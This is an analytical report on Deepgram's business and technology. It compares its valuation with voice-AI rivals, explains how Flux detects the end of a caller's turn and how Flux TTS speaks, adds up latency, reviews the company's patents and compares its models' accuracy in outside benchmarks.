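| Company | Date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram | January 2026 | $1.3 billion | $60 million | 22 |
| ElevenLabs | February 2026 | $11 billion | $330 million | 33 |
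| ElevenLabs | September 2026 | $22 billion | $600 to $700 million | 31 to 37 |
| Recall.ai | September 2025 | $250 million | about $20 million | 12.8 |
| AssemblyAI | December 2023 | $300 million | $4.9 million | 61 |
| LiveKit | January 2026 | $1 billion | Not published | Unknown |

ElevenLabs started with text-to-speech and now competes with Deepgram at every stage of a voice agent. Its revenue figures in the table come from Sacra's *ElevenLabs*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that the company's own figure for the start of 2026 was slightly higher, at $350 million. The September valuation comes from a tender offer, which brought no new money to the company. Staff and earlier investors sold $300 million of existing shares, according to Dina's *‘Let our people share in some of the value’* (2026).

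Investors pay more for a dollar of ElevenLabs' revenue than for a dollar of Deepgram's. One reason is growth. Sacra estimates that ElevenLabs grew by 175% in 2025 and Deepgram by 114%, although ElevenLabs was already more than five times as large. Another reason may be that ElevenLabs sells more finished products directly to the businesses that use them, and a supplier whose brand the end customer knows is harder to replace than one hidden inside another company's software. ElevenLabs (2026) reported that its voice agents handled more than 15 million conversations a week and that revenue from them had more than tripled since February.

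Recall.ai is closer to Deepgram because it also sells an API to software companies, for recording online meetings. It was growing faster than Deepgram, at 211% a year by January 2026, according to Sacra's *Recall.ai at $31M/year growing 211% YoY* (2026), but investors in September 2025 had paid only 12.8 times revenue. Deepgram looks expensive by comparison, though Recall.ai was much smaller and its investors could not have known how fast it would grow over the next few months.

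AssemblyAI is the most direct rival, since it also began with speech-to-text for developers, but the evidence about its price is poor. The revenue figure is an estimate from the data site GetLatka (*AssemblyAI revenue, valuation & funding*), and the valuation is three years old. The multiple of 61 times revenue mostly shows what investors would pay for a small AI company in 2023.

LiveKit raised $100 million nine days after Deepgram's announcement, and Wispr, which makes a dictation app, reached a $2 billion valuation in August. Fortune (2026) reported Wispr's claim that revenue had jumped by more than 150% in each of four consecutive quarters, but gave no dollar amount. These deals show that Deepgram's valuation was ordinary for voice AI in 2026, but not that it was right, because the same enthusiasm may have raised all the prices.

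Ada, a Toronto company that sells customer-service agents, is a warning about such periods. Investors valued it at $1.2 billion in 2021, near the peak of the pandemic boom in technology shares. In November 2026 it agreed to merge with Dialpad, an American seller of business phone software, in a deal that reportedly valued it at about 600 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Ada to merge with Dialpad* (2026). That is roughly US$420 million, about 65% less than in 2021. Ada's owners are being paid in shares, so this figure depends on what the shares turn out to be worth. Ada started with an older kind of chatbot and had to rebuild its product around language models. Deepgram could face a similar problem if speech-to-speech models replace the cascades its products serve.

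### How large the market could be

In Deepgram's announcement, Elizabeth de Saint-Aignan, a partner at AVP, justified the investment by comparing the company to Stripe, which processes online payments. She expected Deepgram to supply the technology behind an "emerging trillion-dollar B2B [business-to-business] Voice AI economy". Stephenson agreed, telling SiliconANGLE, "I think it's a trillion-dollar market easily." A year earlier, Deepgram had put the market for voice agents at $50 billion.

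Forecasts for the products Deepgram sells are far smaller. Sacra cites projections of $8.3 billion for speech-to-text APIs in 2030 and $10 billion for text-to-speech in 2029, but doesn't name the forecasters. If text-to-speech grows for one more year at the projected 19.1%, the two markets will total about $20 billion in 2030, or about 2% of $1 trillion.

The two numbers probably measure different things. AVP did not define its trillion dollars, but a "voice AI economy" could include all the business that companies do through voice agents, or the wages of the people whose work the agents take over. The comparison with Stripe supports this reading, because a payments company handles large sums and keeps a small percentage as its fee. Deepgram would similarly earn a few cents a minute from a call in which a customer might buy a car.

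Forecasts like these are often wrong, and the one for speech-to-text has the market growing only 14.1% a year, much slower than Deepgram. But the Series C price could be justified without a trillion-dollar market. The $371 million to $945 million of revenue calculated above would be about 2% to 5% of a $20 billion market. Whether Deepgram can win that share depends more on competition than on the size of the market.

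### Is speech recognition becoming a commodity?

One of the main risks Sacra lists for Deepgram is that speech recognition becomes a commodity, a product so similar from one supplier to the next that customers choose by price. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model that anyone can download and run, is good enough for many simple uses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can sell speech recognition cheaply as part of a larger cloud contract. Switching suppliers is also fairly easy. Sacra writes in its profile of ElevenLabs that companies building voice agents mix speech-to-text suppliers according to speed and cost.

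Deepgram's price list supports this view. Live Nova-3 transcription costs 29 cents an hour, 38% less than the 0.77 cents a minute that Sacra recorded. Customers still on Deepgram's older models pay more, up to 99 cents an hour. Rivals also compete on price. Picovoice, whose speech recognition runs on the customer's own devices, promises to beat a Deepgram customer's current bill by at least 25% in its *Deepgram Pricing and On-device, Cross-platform, Cost-effective Alternative*. This is advertising, but Picovoice would only make such an offer if it expected buyers to care about price.

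New suppliers also keep appearing. ElevenLabs released a new live transcription model in November 2026. Wispr launched a voice AI model along with its August funding round, according to PYMNTS's *Wispr Flow Raises $280 Million and Debuts Voice AI Model* (2026). If a company that makes an app can build its own model, other large buyers of speech technology may do the same.

One good reply to this argument is that transcription is a small part of the cost of a voice agent. Flux accounts for 0.65 cents, or about 9%, of an agent that costs 7.5 cents a minute. A customer who switched to a supplier at half the price would save about 3 cents on a ten-minute call, and one misheard account number could cost more than that in staff time. Buyers of voice agents therefore have reason to pay for better recognition, as long as they can tell that it is better. The reply is weaker for call centres that transcribe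 millions of recorded calls, because transcription is most of their bill and a few errors do little harm.

Deepgram also offers to adapt its models to a customer's own vocabulary and recordings. Stephenson told theCUBE in August that Deepgram was "unique" in offering models that improve themselves for a particular use. Three months later, in *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026), ElevenLabs announced a new medical transcription model and said that customers would soon be able to adapt its voice models with data from their own calls. ElevenLabs now also lets customers run its software on their own premises, which had been another reason to choose Deepgram. Both features may still be advantages for Deepgram, but they are no longer exclusive to it.

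Low costs could protect Deepgram for longer. The cheapest producer in a commodity business can still make money, and Deepgram has worked on efficiency for years. One of the patents it received in 2025 covers a way to group and process audio that keeps hardware from sitting idle for long. If its margin really was above 85%, Deepgram can survive price cuts that would ruin a less efficient rival. But Google or Amazon could sell at a loss indefinitely.

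Deepgram's main strategy is to sell more than transcription. A supplier of only one stage of a voice agent is easier to replace, as Sacra's *Deepgram consolidates voice AI stack* argues, so Deepgram, ElevenLabs and Cartesia, a text-to-speech company, have all expanded to cover the whole agent. Sacra's *Deepgram selling full voice stack* adds that Deepgram can charge for each further stage. On Deepgram's price list, a full agent costs more than ten times as much per minute as transcription. The purchase of Daily, which makes Pipecat, extends the strategy to the network that carries the calls.

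Bundling may only move the price competition from transcription to whole agents, because rivals are bundling too. It also puts Deepgram in competition with some of its customers. Vapi, for example, buys Deepgram's speech recognition and sells businesses a platform that combines it with a language model, a voice and a phone line. Deepgram's Voice Agent API does much of the same job. Vapi could respond by sending more of its calls to another speech-to-text supplier, and Deepgram would lose some of the transcription revenue it was trying to build on.

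## How the models decide when to speak, and how they speak

Deepgram built control over the timing of a conversation into Flux, its speech-to-text model for voice agents. Callers rarely notice when a business changes its transcription supplier, but they notice when an agent interrupts them or leaves an awkward silence, so a supplier that controls timing is harder to replace. In August 2026, Deepgram added Flux TTS, a voice designed for the same calls.

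### Why silence is a poor guide

Most systems detect the end of a turn by waiting for silence. A voice activity detector (VAD), a small neural network, labels each slice of sound as speech or not speech. LiveKit's *Using a transformer to improve end of turn detection* explains that a slice without speech starts a timer, and the agent replies if the caller stays quiet long enough. This takes little computing power. The detector that Qiu and colleagues used for their hospital receptionist takes up two megabytes and labels a 32-millisecond slice in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

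But people also fall silent in the middle of a sentence, for instance to look for an insurance card. According to Deepgram, a pause for thought lasts about as long as the silence after a finished turn, so no timer setting works well. If the timer is short, the agent interrupts people who are thinking, and if it is long, everyone else has to wait. The detector can also mistake background noise for speech.

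One of Deepgram's older methods looks for gaps between transcribed words instead. In an example from Deepgram's documentation, the gap must last at least two seconds. A speaker finishes "This is a test" at 3.4 seconds and starts again at 5.5 with "I'm going to continue". The system detects the 2.1-second gap when it transcribes the new words, so it signals the end of the utterance just as the speaker resumes.

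Some developers therefore added a separate model to detect whether the caller has finished speaking. LiveKit released one in 2024 that works from the transcript. Such a model can learn that "I'd like to see Doctor" needs another word, however long the caller pauses. LiveKit reports that later versions cut unwanted interruptions by 39%. But waiting for the transcript adds delay, and errors in the transcript can lead to wrong predictions.

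Sometimes the transcript doesn't show whether a speaker has finished. In an example from LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection*, a caller says "I would like to order one large pizza" and pauses. The transcript is the same whether the caller has finished or is about to add a garlic bread. The sound often differs, because pitch tends to fall at the end of a finished request and rise when more is coming.

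Speech-to-speech models still have to decide when a caller has finished speaking. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes a similar choice for developers who use the company's real-time audio service, between a mode that waits for silence and one that relies on the caller's words.

### One model for the words and the turn

Flux transcribes speech and detects the end of a turn with one model. About four times a second, it outputs the transcript so far and its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the turn is over. It works from the sound as well as the words, so it can use pitch and rhythm. At launch, Deepgram called Flux the first speech recognition model "built for conversation, not transcription". However, *Evaluating End-of-Turn (Turn Detection) Models* (Kearney and Luu, 2025), by two Deepgram employees, puts AssemblyAI's Universal-Streaming in the same category of all-in-one models.

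Kearney and Luu first asked labellers to mark "End-of-Thought" in recordings, but the labellers found the term confusing. For example, "It's nice to meet you. Thank you for coming today" could be one thought or two. Kearney and Luu then changed the label to "End-of-Turn", meaning a point where a voice agent could naturally start speaking, and the labellers became much more confident in their answers.

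Flux processes sound as it arrives so that a transcript is ready when the turn ends. Many other systems wait for a pause and then transcribe the stretch of sound before it in isolation, a method that Deepgram's *Latency, Concurrency and True Streaming* calls "fast batching". Fast batching lets one chip handle stretches from many calls together, but transcription can't start until the pause, and the model can't use anything the caller said earlier. Flux keeps its intermediate results in memory and adds to them.

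Keeping those results makes it harder for calls to share a chip, because calls differ in how much they store and how fast their audio arrives. Standard software wastes time copying the stored results and doing calculations on empty memory. Deepgram wrote its own code to read only the parts in use, which raised the number of calls a chip could handle at the same latency by over 80%. Deepgram (2025) reported a capacity of more than 100 audio streams per chip.

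Flux can also revise a word until the turn ends, whereas Nova-3 finalizes its words at pauses. At any moment, Flux's transcript is its best prediction of what the final text would be if the caller stopped there. The first version sometimes transcribed words before the caller had finished saying them, and occasionally transcribed a stray noise as "Hey" or "I". *Flux Just Got A Little Smarter* (Kearney, 2026) explains that Deepgram retrained the model to put more weight on the transcript at the end of the turn. The new version waits longer when a speaker is in the middle of a word. It makes fewer false starts, but typically takes about 40 milliseconds longer to detect that someone has begun to speak.

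### Events, thresholds and the timeout

Flux turns its transcript and confidence into four events, which tell the customer's program what to do.

| Event | What it means | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| StartOfTurn | The caller has started speaking | Stops the agent's voice if it is talking |
| EagerEndOfTurn | The caller has probably finished | Starts preparing a reply |
| TurnResumed | The caller has gone on speaking | Throws that reply away |
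| EndOfTurn | The caller has almost certainly finished | Gives the reply |

A StartOfTurn event always comes with at least one transcribed word, so a cough is less likely to stop the agent than it would be with a silence detector. Flux needs enough of the first word to recognize it, which takes time, but the word helps the program distinguish a real interruption from an "mm-hm" that only means the caller is listening. At launch, Deepgram listed automatic recognition of such sounds as future work. The agent's own voice can still cause trouble if it echoes into the caller's microphone.

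Developers can adjust when the other events occur. According to Deepgram's *End-of-turn detection parameters*, EndOfTurn requires a confidence of 0.7 by default, or 0.8 in the Voice Agent API, and developers can choose any value from 0.5 to 1. A lower value makes the agent faster and more likely to interrupt. The two middle events are off until the developer sets a threshold for EagerEndOfTurn. That threshold must be between 0.3 and 0.9 and can't be higher than the one for EndOfTurn.

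Flux still uses a silence timer as a backup. If the caller says nothing for five seconds, Flux ends the turn regardless of its confidence, and new speech resets the timer. Developers can set this limit anywhere from half a second to a minute. For medical or legal transcription, Deepgram suggests a confidence threshold of 0.85 and an eight-second limit. For fast customer service, it suggests a threshold of 0.7, an early signal at 0.4, and a six-second limit.

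LiveKit objects to building turn detection into speech-to-text, because a customer who changes supplier then also changes how the agent handles pauses and interruptions. LiveKit's own detector, which now analyzes the audio directly, works with any supplier's speech-to-text. LiveKit has a commercial reason to prefer this, since it sells the software that connects the parts, but the objection is valid. The same dependence helps Deepgram. Transcription is at risk of becoming a commodity, and a customer who has spent weeks adjusting Flux's thresholds has a reason to stay.

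A customer can use Flux without its turn detection by setting the threshold to 1 and sending a message called ForceEndTurn when another detector, or a person releasing a push-to-talk button, ends the turn. Flux then only transcribes, which is the part of its job that a rival could most easily replace.

### "Hi I need to cancel my subscription please"

Deepgram's *Understanding the Flux STT state machine* follows one sentence from start to finish. The times below show how much sound Flux has received.

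| Time | Event | Transcript | Confidence that the turn is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Update | None | 0.1 |
| 0.6 s | StartOfTurn | Hi I | 0.1 |
| 0.8 s | Update | Hi I need to | 0.1 |
| 1.0 s | Update | Hi I need to cancel my subscription. | 0.3 |
| 1.1 s | EagerEndOfTurn | Unchanged | 0.3 |
| 1.2 s | TurnResumed | Hi I need to cancel my subscription please | 0.1 |
| 1.4 s | Update | Hi I need to cancel my subscription please. | 0.3 |
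| 1.5 s | EagerEndOfTurn | Unchanged | 0.3 |
| 1.6 s | Update | Unchanged | 0.5 |
| 1.7 s | EndOfTurn | Unchanged | 0.7 |

At 1.1 seconds, the caller has said a complete sentence, and Flux has added a full stop. The program sends the text to the language model, which starts writing a reply. A tenth of a second later, Flux detects "please", removes the full stop and lowers its confidence to 0.1. The program cancels the request. It sends the longer sentence at 1.5 seconds, so the language model has been working for 200 milliseconds when Flux confirms at 1.7 seconds that the turn is over.

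The first reply would probably have been fine, because "please" doesn't change what the caller wants. Flux withdraws the signal anyway, because it guarantees that the final transcript will exactly match the most recent early transcript. This wastes some calls to the language model, but it lets the program use a prepared reply without checking whether the caller's words have changed.

The example shows the order of events, but its timing is unrealistic. The caller starts speaking at 0.42 seconds and has said eight words by 1.2 seconds. That is about 600 words a minute, or four times the speed of normal conversation.

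### What an early reply gains and costs

Deepgram's launch post states that EagerEndOfTurn arrives 150 to 250 milliseconds before EndOfTurn if the developer sets its threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. This setting increases calls to the language model by 50 to 70%, so for every 100 turns the program makes 150 to 170 calls and discards 50 to 70 of them. Deepgram's *Optimize voice agent latency with Eager End of Turn* gives the same increase in calls but a smaller time gain of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

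One customer's typical time saving falls within both ranges, but its largest savings exceed them. Telnyx, a phone and internet company that offers Flux in its voice agents, turned on early replies for all of them in January 2026. Its *Eager end-of-turn enabled by default for Deepgram Flux STT* (2026) reports a median saving of about 150 milliseconds on turns where the early signal occurs, and about 350 milliseconds for the 5% of turns that gain the most.

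The discarded calls cost money even when the program cancels them quickly. Language model suppliers generally charge for the text they receive as well as the text they write, and each call includes the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Deepgram's discount for customers who bring their own language model suggests that the model costs about 1 cent a minute. At that rate, 50 to 70% more calls would add at most 0.5 to 0.7 cents a minute to an agent that costs 7.5 cents a minute. That seems a reasonable price for a noticeably quicker reply, though a more expensive model would raise it. For customers who pay the all-inclusive price, the extra cost probably comes out of Deepgram's margin.

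Developers can reduce the waste by raising the early threshold, but the signal then comes later and saves less time. Deepgram also suggests writing early drafts with a smaller model and calling the full one only at EndOfTurn. That is cheaper, but the full model starts no earlier, so the caller waits almost as long unless the agent can use the draft.

Early replies are riskier when the agent can take actions. The Voice Agent API holds back the agent's voice until Flux confirms the end of the turn, so the caller never hears a discarded reply. But by default it doesn't hold back function calls. Deepgram's *Speculative replies & turn confirmation* gives the example of a caller who says "that's all I need", which prompts the agent to hang up. The caller then adds, "actually, put me through to a person", but the call has already ended by the time the agent cancels the function.

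Deepgram's remedy is a setting called defer_until_eot, which makes a function wait until the turn is over. In Qiu and colleagues' hospital receptionist, a developer would apply it to booking and cancelling appointments. The three functions that only look things up could still run early, and they account for most of the time saved.

The default favours speed, so a developer who overlooks the setting may not notice until the agent books an appointment that a patient doesn't want. Applying the setting to only some functions can also cause errors, because a function without it doesn't wait for earlier calls to functions that have it. If the developer defers the booking but not the text message that confirms it, the patient could receive a confirmation for an appointment that the agent never makes.

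### How Flux TTS speaks

Most text-to-speech models generate each reply separately, so in a long call the voice can sound warm in one reply and flat in the next. In *Introducing Flux TTS*, Scarlett (2026) attributes the new model's more consistent voice partly to its training on real conversations and partly to how it retains context from the call. She describes three features of the design, but Deepgram has not published enough detail for outsiders to check how much each one contributes.

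The first is a neural audio codec. Good-quality digital sound contains tens of thousands of measurements per second, too many for a model to predict efficiently one at a time. A codec uses one neural network to compress sound into a much shorter series of codes and another to turn the codes back into sound, so the speech model only has to predict the codes. Anything the codec can't represent, such as a slight catch in the voice, is lost however good the speech model is. Scarlett contrasts Flux TTS's "high-fidelity" codec with the "lossy" ones in most other products, and places it in the same family as recent research from Kyutai, Meta and Google. Those groups' best-known codecs are lossy too, so the difference is probably one of degree.

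Flux TTS also starts speaking before it has the whole reply. Scarlett writes that standard models process all of their input first, so a longer reply means a longer wait. Flux TTS alternates between taking in text and producing sound, and the first sound arrives in under 200 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, and in 80 milliseconds at best.

This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Flux TTS, because developers already avoid most of the wait with a sentence buffer, which passes on each sentence as soon as the language model completes it. Compared with a sentence buffer, Flux TTS can save at most the time the language model takes to complete the first sentence, which was 143 milliseconds in Qiu and colleagues' test. To save that time, Pipecat, the free framework for building voice agents, sends the language model's output straight to Flux TTS. Flux TTS still has to wait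 for some text, because whether "Dr." is pronounced "Doctor" or "Drive" can depend on the next word. According to Deepgram's documentation, its server divides the text at the ends of sentences and clauses. Clauses are usually shorter than sentences, so the wait should be shorter than with a sentence buffer.

The third feature is the model's memory. Most language and speech models are transformers, which keep a record of every earlier piece of text or sound and compare each new piece with all of them. The record grows throughout the call, and so does the work for each new piece. After n pieces, the total number of comparisons is roughly

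1 + 2 + 3 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2

If a model handles ten pieces a second, a ten-minute call has 6,000 pieces and needs about 18 million comparisons. A twenty-minute call needs about 72 million, four times as many for twice the length. Suppliers can limit the comparisons by clearing the memory after each reply, but the voice then starts afresh every time.

Flux TTS uses Mamba, a type of state-space model, instead. Mamba keeps a fixed set of numbers, the state, and updates it with each new piece. In simplified form:

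new state = A × old state + B × new piece

output = C × new state

A controls how much of the past the model keeps, B controls how much of the new piece it adds, and C controls what it reads out. Mamba adjusts these as it goes, so it can keep an important piece and let a filler word fade. The state is the same size after an hour as after a second, and each new piece takes the same amount of work.

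Mamba's memory has a fixed size, so it loses some detail. A transformer can look back at the exact sound of a surname from the first minute, whereas Mamba has only what remains of it in the state. A summary may be enough to preserve the general tone and pace of a voice, but Scarlett is also supposed to keep pronunciation consistent over a whole call, which is harder with this design.

The memory lasts only as long as the connection, which Deepgram closes after an hour, or after a minute without a message from the customer's program. Few customer service calls last an hour, but a program that reconnects for any other reason also loses the established tone. During early access, Pipecat had to reconnect whenever a caller interrupted, because Deepgram had not yet released a command for stopping a reply. Deepgram has since released one, and the voice now keeps its memory through an interruption.

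Flux TTS does not yet respond to how the caller sounds. Scarlett writes that the voice becomes empathetic when a customer is frustrated, but also that the agent will start responding to "how the caller actually sounds" only when Flux speech-to-text and Flux TTS share information directly, which was still a plan in August. Until then, the voice's tone depends on text. If an angry caller says "fine, thanks" and the language model writes a cheerful answer, Flux TTS will presumably say it cheerfully. The protocol Deepgram introduced in October is another attempt to solve this problem.

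### What the caller heard before interrupting

An agent produces speech much faster than the caller can listen to it. The ElevenLabs model in Qiu and colleagues' test ran at 10 to 20 times the speed of speech, so a ten-second answer was ready in a second or less. If the caller interrupts after three seconds, the language model has already written the whole answer. Unless the program corrects the record of the conversation, the language model will continue as if the caller had heard everything, even details such as an instruction not to eat before the appointment.

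Deepgram's *Interruption handling* describes how Flux TTS helps prevent this. When Flux speech-to-text sends StartOfTurn, the customer's program immediately stops playing the agent's voice. It then sends Flux TTS an Interrupt message stating how much audio it has played, which is 2,340 milliseconds in Deepgram's example. Flux TTS returns the text it matches to that audio, "Sure, I can help you cancel your subscription", and the text the caller missed, "Let me pull up your account". The program adds only the first part to the conversation history.

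Scarlett writes that the server reports "exactly what the caller heard", but the server relies on the program's measurement of how much audio has played. If the program leaves out the playing time, Flux TTS can't divide the text. On a phone call, sound that the program counts as played may still be on its way through the network, so the caller may have heard a word or two less than the server reports. The program also has to count playing time from the start of the session. If it restarts the count with each reply, Flux TTS can reject the number and ignore the interruption.

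### Adding up the delay

Deepgram has given two limits for the total delay. Stephenson's was 500 milliseconds, and Scarlett writes that callers start to notice lag at around 800 milliseconds. With Flux, the delay has three main parts.

Deepgram's *Migrating from Nova-3 to Flux STT* reports that Flux detects the end of a turn in a median of about 260 milliseconds at the default settings. The transcript is ready at the same moment, so transcription adds no delay. Qiu and colleagues measured 296 milliseconds to the language model's first token (a word or part of a word) with a small model on their own hardware, and a median of 457 milliseconds with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini over the internet. Flux TTS adds 80 to 200 milliseconds.

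| | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Flux detects the end of the turn | 260 ms | 260 ms |
| Language model's first token | 296 ms | 457 ms |
| First sound from Flux TTS | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | 636 ms | 917 ms |
| Total with an early reply | 386 to 486 ms | 667 to 767 ms |

The faster case meets the 800-millisecond limit, and the slower one meets it only with an early reply. To meet the 500-millisecond limit without an early reply, the language model would have to produce its first token within 160 milliseconds, even with Flux TTS at its fastest.

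Real calls will usually be slower than these totals. The table leaves out the time sound takes to travel between the caller, the agent's program and Deepgram. Deepgram's launch post measures turn detection in "audio time", which is how much sound follows the caller's last word before Flux signals the end of the turn. The 260 milliseconds may therefore not include all the computing time. That figure is for a threshold of 0.7, and the Voice Agent API's default of 0.8 should take longer. Flux TTS may also need more than one token before it can start.

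The slowest turns matter too, because callers remember them. According to the launch post, Flux typically takes at least a second to detect the end of one turn in ten, and at least 1.5 seconds for one in twenty. Those turns exceed Deepgram's own 800-millisecond limit before the language model has started, though the company calls this speed "fast enough to feel natural even at its slowest".

Turns that need a function call take longer still. If the hospital receptionist has to check Doctor Lee's schedule, the language model must write a complete function request, wait for the calendar's response and then start its reply. Qiu and colleagues' self-hosted model typically took 337 milliseconds to produce its first token and 34 milliseconds for each later one. A 20-token request would take almost a second, and the whole delay would be about 1.7 seconds plus the time the calendar takes. An early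 reply would save only a small part of this. Many agents fill the gap by saying something like "let me check that for you".

Even so, Flux improves on the usual arrangement. Hugging Face's *The Voice Agent Latency Playbook* measured an agent that used Nova-3 and waited for at least half a second of silence. Over 23 simple turns, the median was 554 milliseconds for detecting the end of the turn, 566 for the language model and 243 for the voice, and the caller waited 1,392 in all. If Deepgram's figures for Flux and Flux TTS replaced the turn-detection and voice times, the wait would fall to between about 940 and 1,060 milliseconds. The language model, for which Deepgram still relies on other companies, would then account for more than half of the wait.

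A quoted latency may be the best case rather than the typical one. In a 2024 talk, Stephenson said an agent from Daily, which used Deepgram's speech models, had a round-trip time below 500 milliseconds. According to AI Engineer's summary of the talk, Daily's own post gave 500 milliseconds as the best case and 800 as the median.

### What the three patents cover

In its funding announcement, Deepgram cited three US patents granted in 2025 as evidence of its lead in research. The patents' abstracts describe methods for recognizing speech, running many models efficiently and searching recordings.

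US patent 12,380,880 covers a way to join a speech recognition model to a transformer. The transformer receives the first model's internal numbers, and the company trains the two as a single model, according to the abstract in IPqwery's *Deepgram, Inc*. During training, engineers can hold some layers fixed while others learn. A simpler design would have the transformer correct text written by the first model, but text leaves out much of what that model picked up from the sound. For example, a word that could have been "fifteen" or "fifty" appears in the text as only one of them. Many recent speech models also feed the output of an audio network into a transformer, so the patent's value depends on how broadly courts would read its claims.

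US 12,334,075 deals with the cost of running many customized models. A hospital and a bank may each have their own version of a speech model, but a chip can't hold every customer's version, and loading a different one for each request wastes time. Deepgram's *Hardware efficient automatic speech recognition* (2025) describes a system that identifies which models each request needs, groups requests that need the same ones and processes each group while those models are loaded. It can also put urgent requests first, so that live conversations go ahead of old recordings, and split up long recordings and put the results back in order. Of the three patents, this one has the clearest connection to Deepgram's business, because customized models are one of the company's selling points and low computing costs protect its margin.

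Deepgram's US patent 12,499,875 covers searching and sorting recordings without relying on a transcript. As a neural network processes sound, it produces internal numbers that represent what it has detected. Deepgram's method stores some of these numbers for each recording, does the same for a search request and looks for the closest match. A call centre could use it to find calls that resemble a known complaint, even if the callers used different words. Patent Leaderboard dates the grant to 16 December 2025, four weeks before the funding announcement, but IPqwery lists three earlier Deepgram patents with the same title, and the company applied for the first in August 2018. The idea goes back to the founders' original problem of searching thousands of hours of audio.

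None of the three abstracts mentions detecting the end of a turn, preparing replies early or generating speech. Deepgram may have since applied for patents on those methods, but applications normally stay secret for 18 months. The patents in the announcement give little sign that Deepgram could stop a rival from building its own version of Flux. LiveKit and AssemblyAI already sell products that do much of what Flux does.

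## How the models perform in tests

Deepgram's patents offer little protection, so it has to win customers with how well its models work. In the company's own tests, its models usually come first. Outside testers agree they are fast, but have found that the best rivals now make about half as many errors.

### Deepgram's own figures

Deepgram's *Introducing Nova-3* (2025) gives the model's median word error rate as 6.84% on live audio and 5.26% on recordings, which is 54.3% and 47.4% lower than competitors' rates. This implies that the competitors' rates were about 15% and 10%. Deepgram's documentation page *models overview* still makes nearly the same comparison, and lists Flux as having "Nova-3 level accuracy".

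The main claim for Flux is that it helps voice agents time their replies. Deepgram reported that Flux cut the delay before a reply by 200 to 600 milliseconds and reduced false interruptions by about 30% compared with silence timers, transcript-based detectors and standalone detection models. If an older agent cut callers off in ten turns out of 100, an agent with Flux would do so in about seven. Deepgram's text doesn't give the starting rate, so the 30% reduction could be large or small in absolute terms.

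Deepgram also ranked Flux first on its Voice-Agent Quality Index, which combines interruptions, missed chances to reply and speed of response into one score. Deepgram invented the index and chose the recordings, which had more background noise and trickier pauses than those in its earlier round of tests. Another company might have weighted the three parts differently and ranked a different model first.

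### Fast, but with twice the errors

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared live speech-to-text models in June on about eight hours of English audio. Half of the score comes from 469 clips of speech like that handled by voice agents, such as a caller asking for a payment plan. A quarter comes from speeches in the European Parliament and a quarter from six companies' earnings calls. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, the voice agent clips are private, so suppliers can't train on them.

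The tester plays each recording at normal speed. A separate detector marks the end of speech, and a timer then runs until the final text arrives.

| Model | Word error rate | Time to final text |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Ink-2, using its own turn detection | 3.59% | 210 ms |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.64% | 140 ms |
| Cartesia Ink-2, using a separate detector | 3.66% | 90 ms |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 6.69% | 60 ms |
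| Deepgram Flux | 7.36% | 20 ms |

Nova-3's error rate of 6.69% is very close to the 6.84% that Deepgram reported in 2025. The recordings were different, but there is no sign that Deepgram exaggerated its model's accuracy. Its comparison with competitors, however, is out of date. Their error rates were supposedly about 15% in early 2025, and the best of them now have rates under 4%. Flux makes 10% more errors than Nova-3, so "Nova-3 level accuracy" is a slight overstatement.

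Flux was the fastest model in the test, but its lead matters little if callers can't notice it. Ink-2 with a separate detector returned its text 70 milliseconds after Flux and made half as many errors, averaging about 0.7 wrong words in a 20-word request compared with about 1.5 for Flux. Deepgram's models also cost more than Ink-2. Artificial Analysis lists Ink-2 at $4 per 1,000 minutes and the ElevenLabs model at $6.50, while Deepgram's list prices come to $4.80 for Nova-3 and $6.50 for Flux.

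The test doesn't measure turn detection, the main reason to buy Flux. The timer starts only after a separate detector has found the end of speech, so the 20 milliseconds don't include the time Flux needs to detect it, and the results can't confirm or refute the claim about false interruptions. A developer who values good turn detection might reasonably accept a few more wrong words.

Competitors have kept improving since June. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) announced in September that the company's new model ranked first for accuracy among the 32 live models on Artificial Analysis' list. The list still included Nova-3, which was then 19 months old.

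### Eleven systems on the same dictation

Nova-3 did worse in a study of dictation, where a person speaks a message and the text goes straight into another app. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues sent the same audio to eleven live systems in October and early November. One member of their team read 106 English messages, such as emails and notes, switching between American, South Asian, British and Irish accents. The reader recorded 73 messages in a quiet room, 17 with a fan running and 16 in a whisper.

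Mansoor and colleagues added two public speech collections to include more voices. In EARS, 107 people read the same passage in a studio, first normally and then in a whisper. In VOiCES, a loudspeaker plays audiobook sentences in a room while a distant microphone records them, sometimes with a television on or several people talking. The table gives word error rates and Nova-3's rank among the eleven systems at their main settings.

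| Audio | Nova-3 | Best system | Nova-3's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, quiet room | 13.6% | 6.9% | Joint last |
| One reader, fan on | 11.4% | 2.5% | Last |
| One reader, whispering | 19.8% | 5.0% | 7th |
| 107 speakers, normal voice | 2.5% | 0.9% | Last |
| 107 speakers, whispering | 4.0% | 1.1% | 6th |
| Distant microphone, quiet room | 10.1% | 4.2% | 10th |
| Distant microphone, television on | 50.4% | 10.3% | Last |
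| Distant microphone, people talking | 94.9% | 38.7% | Last |

Mansoor and colleagues also tested two systems with a setting that removes repeated words and self-corrections. Ten of the thirteen results for the quiet room were between 3.9% and 9.5%.

Part of Nova-3's 13.6% error rate comes from strict scoring. Mansoor and colleagues compared each transcript with the script, so if the reader repeated a word and Nova-3 transcribed the repetition, that counted as an error. Nova-3's rate falls to 9.6% when measured against what the reader actually said. They also scored numbers as written, so "seven" for "7" was an error, but such switches made up only about 7% of Nova-3's English errors. When they applied a standard clean-up that ignores number formats and fillers such as "um", Nova-3's rate fell from 13.6% to 11.2%, but this was the highest of all thirteen models under that scoring, so strict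 scoring doesn't explain its low ranking.

Nova-3 was comparatively reliable on whispers. It left out at most 3% of the reader's whispered words, while four other systems left out between 26% and 32% and missed some messages almost completely. Most of Nova-3's errors were wrong words, which are easier to notice than a missing sentence. Its error rate across the 107 speakers was only 4.0%, but all the speakers read the same well-known passage, which may have been in the systems' training data.

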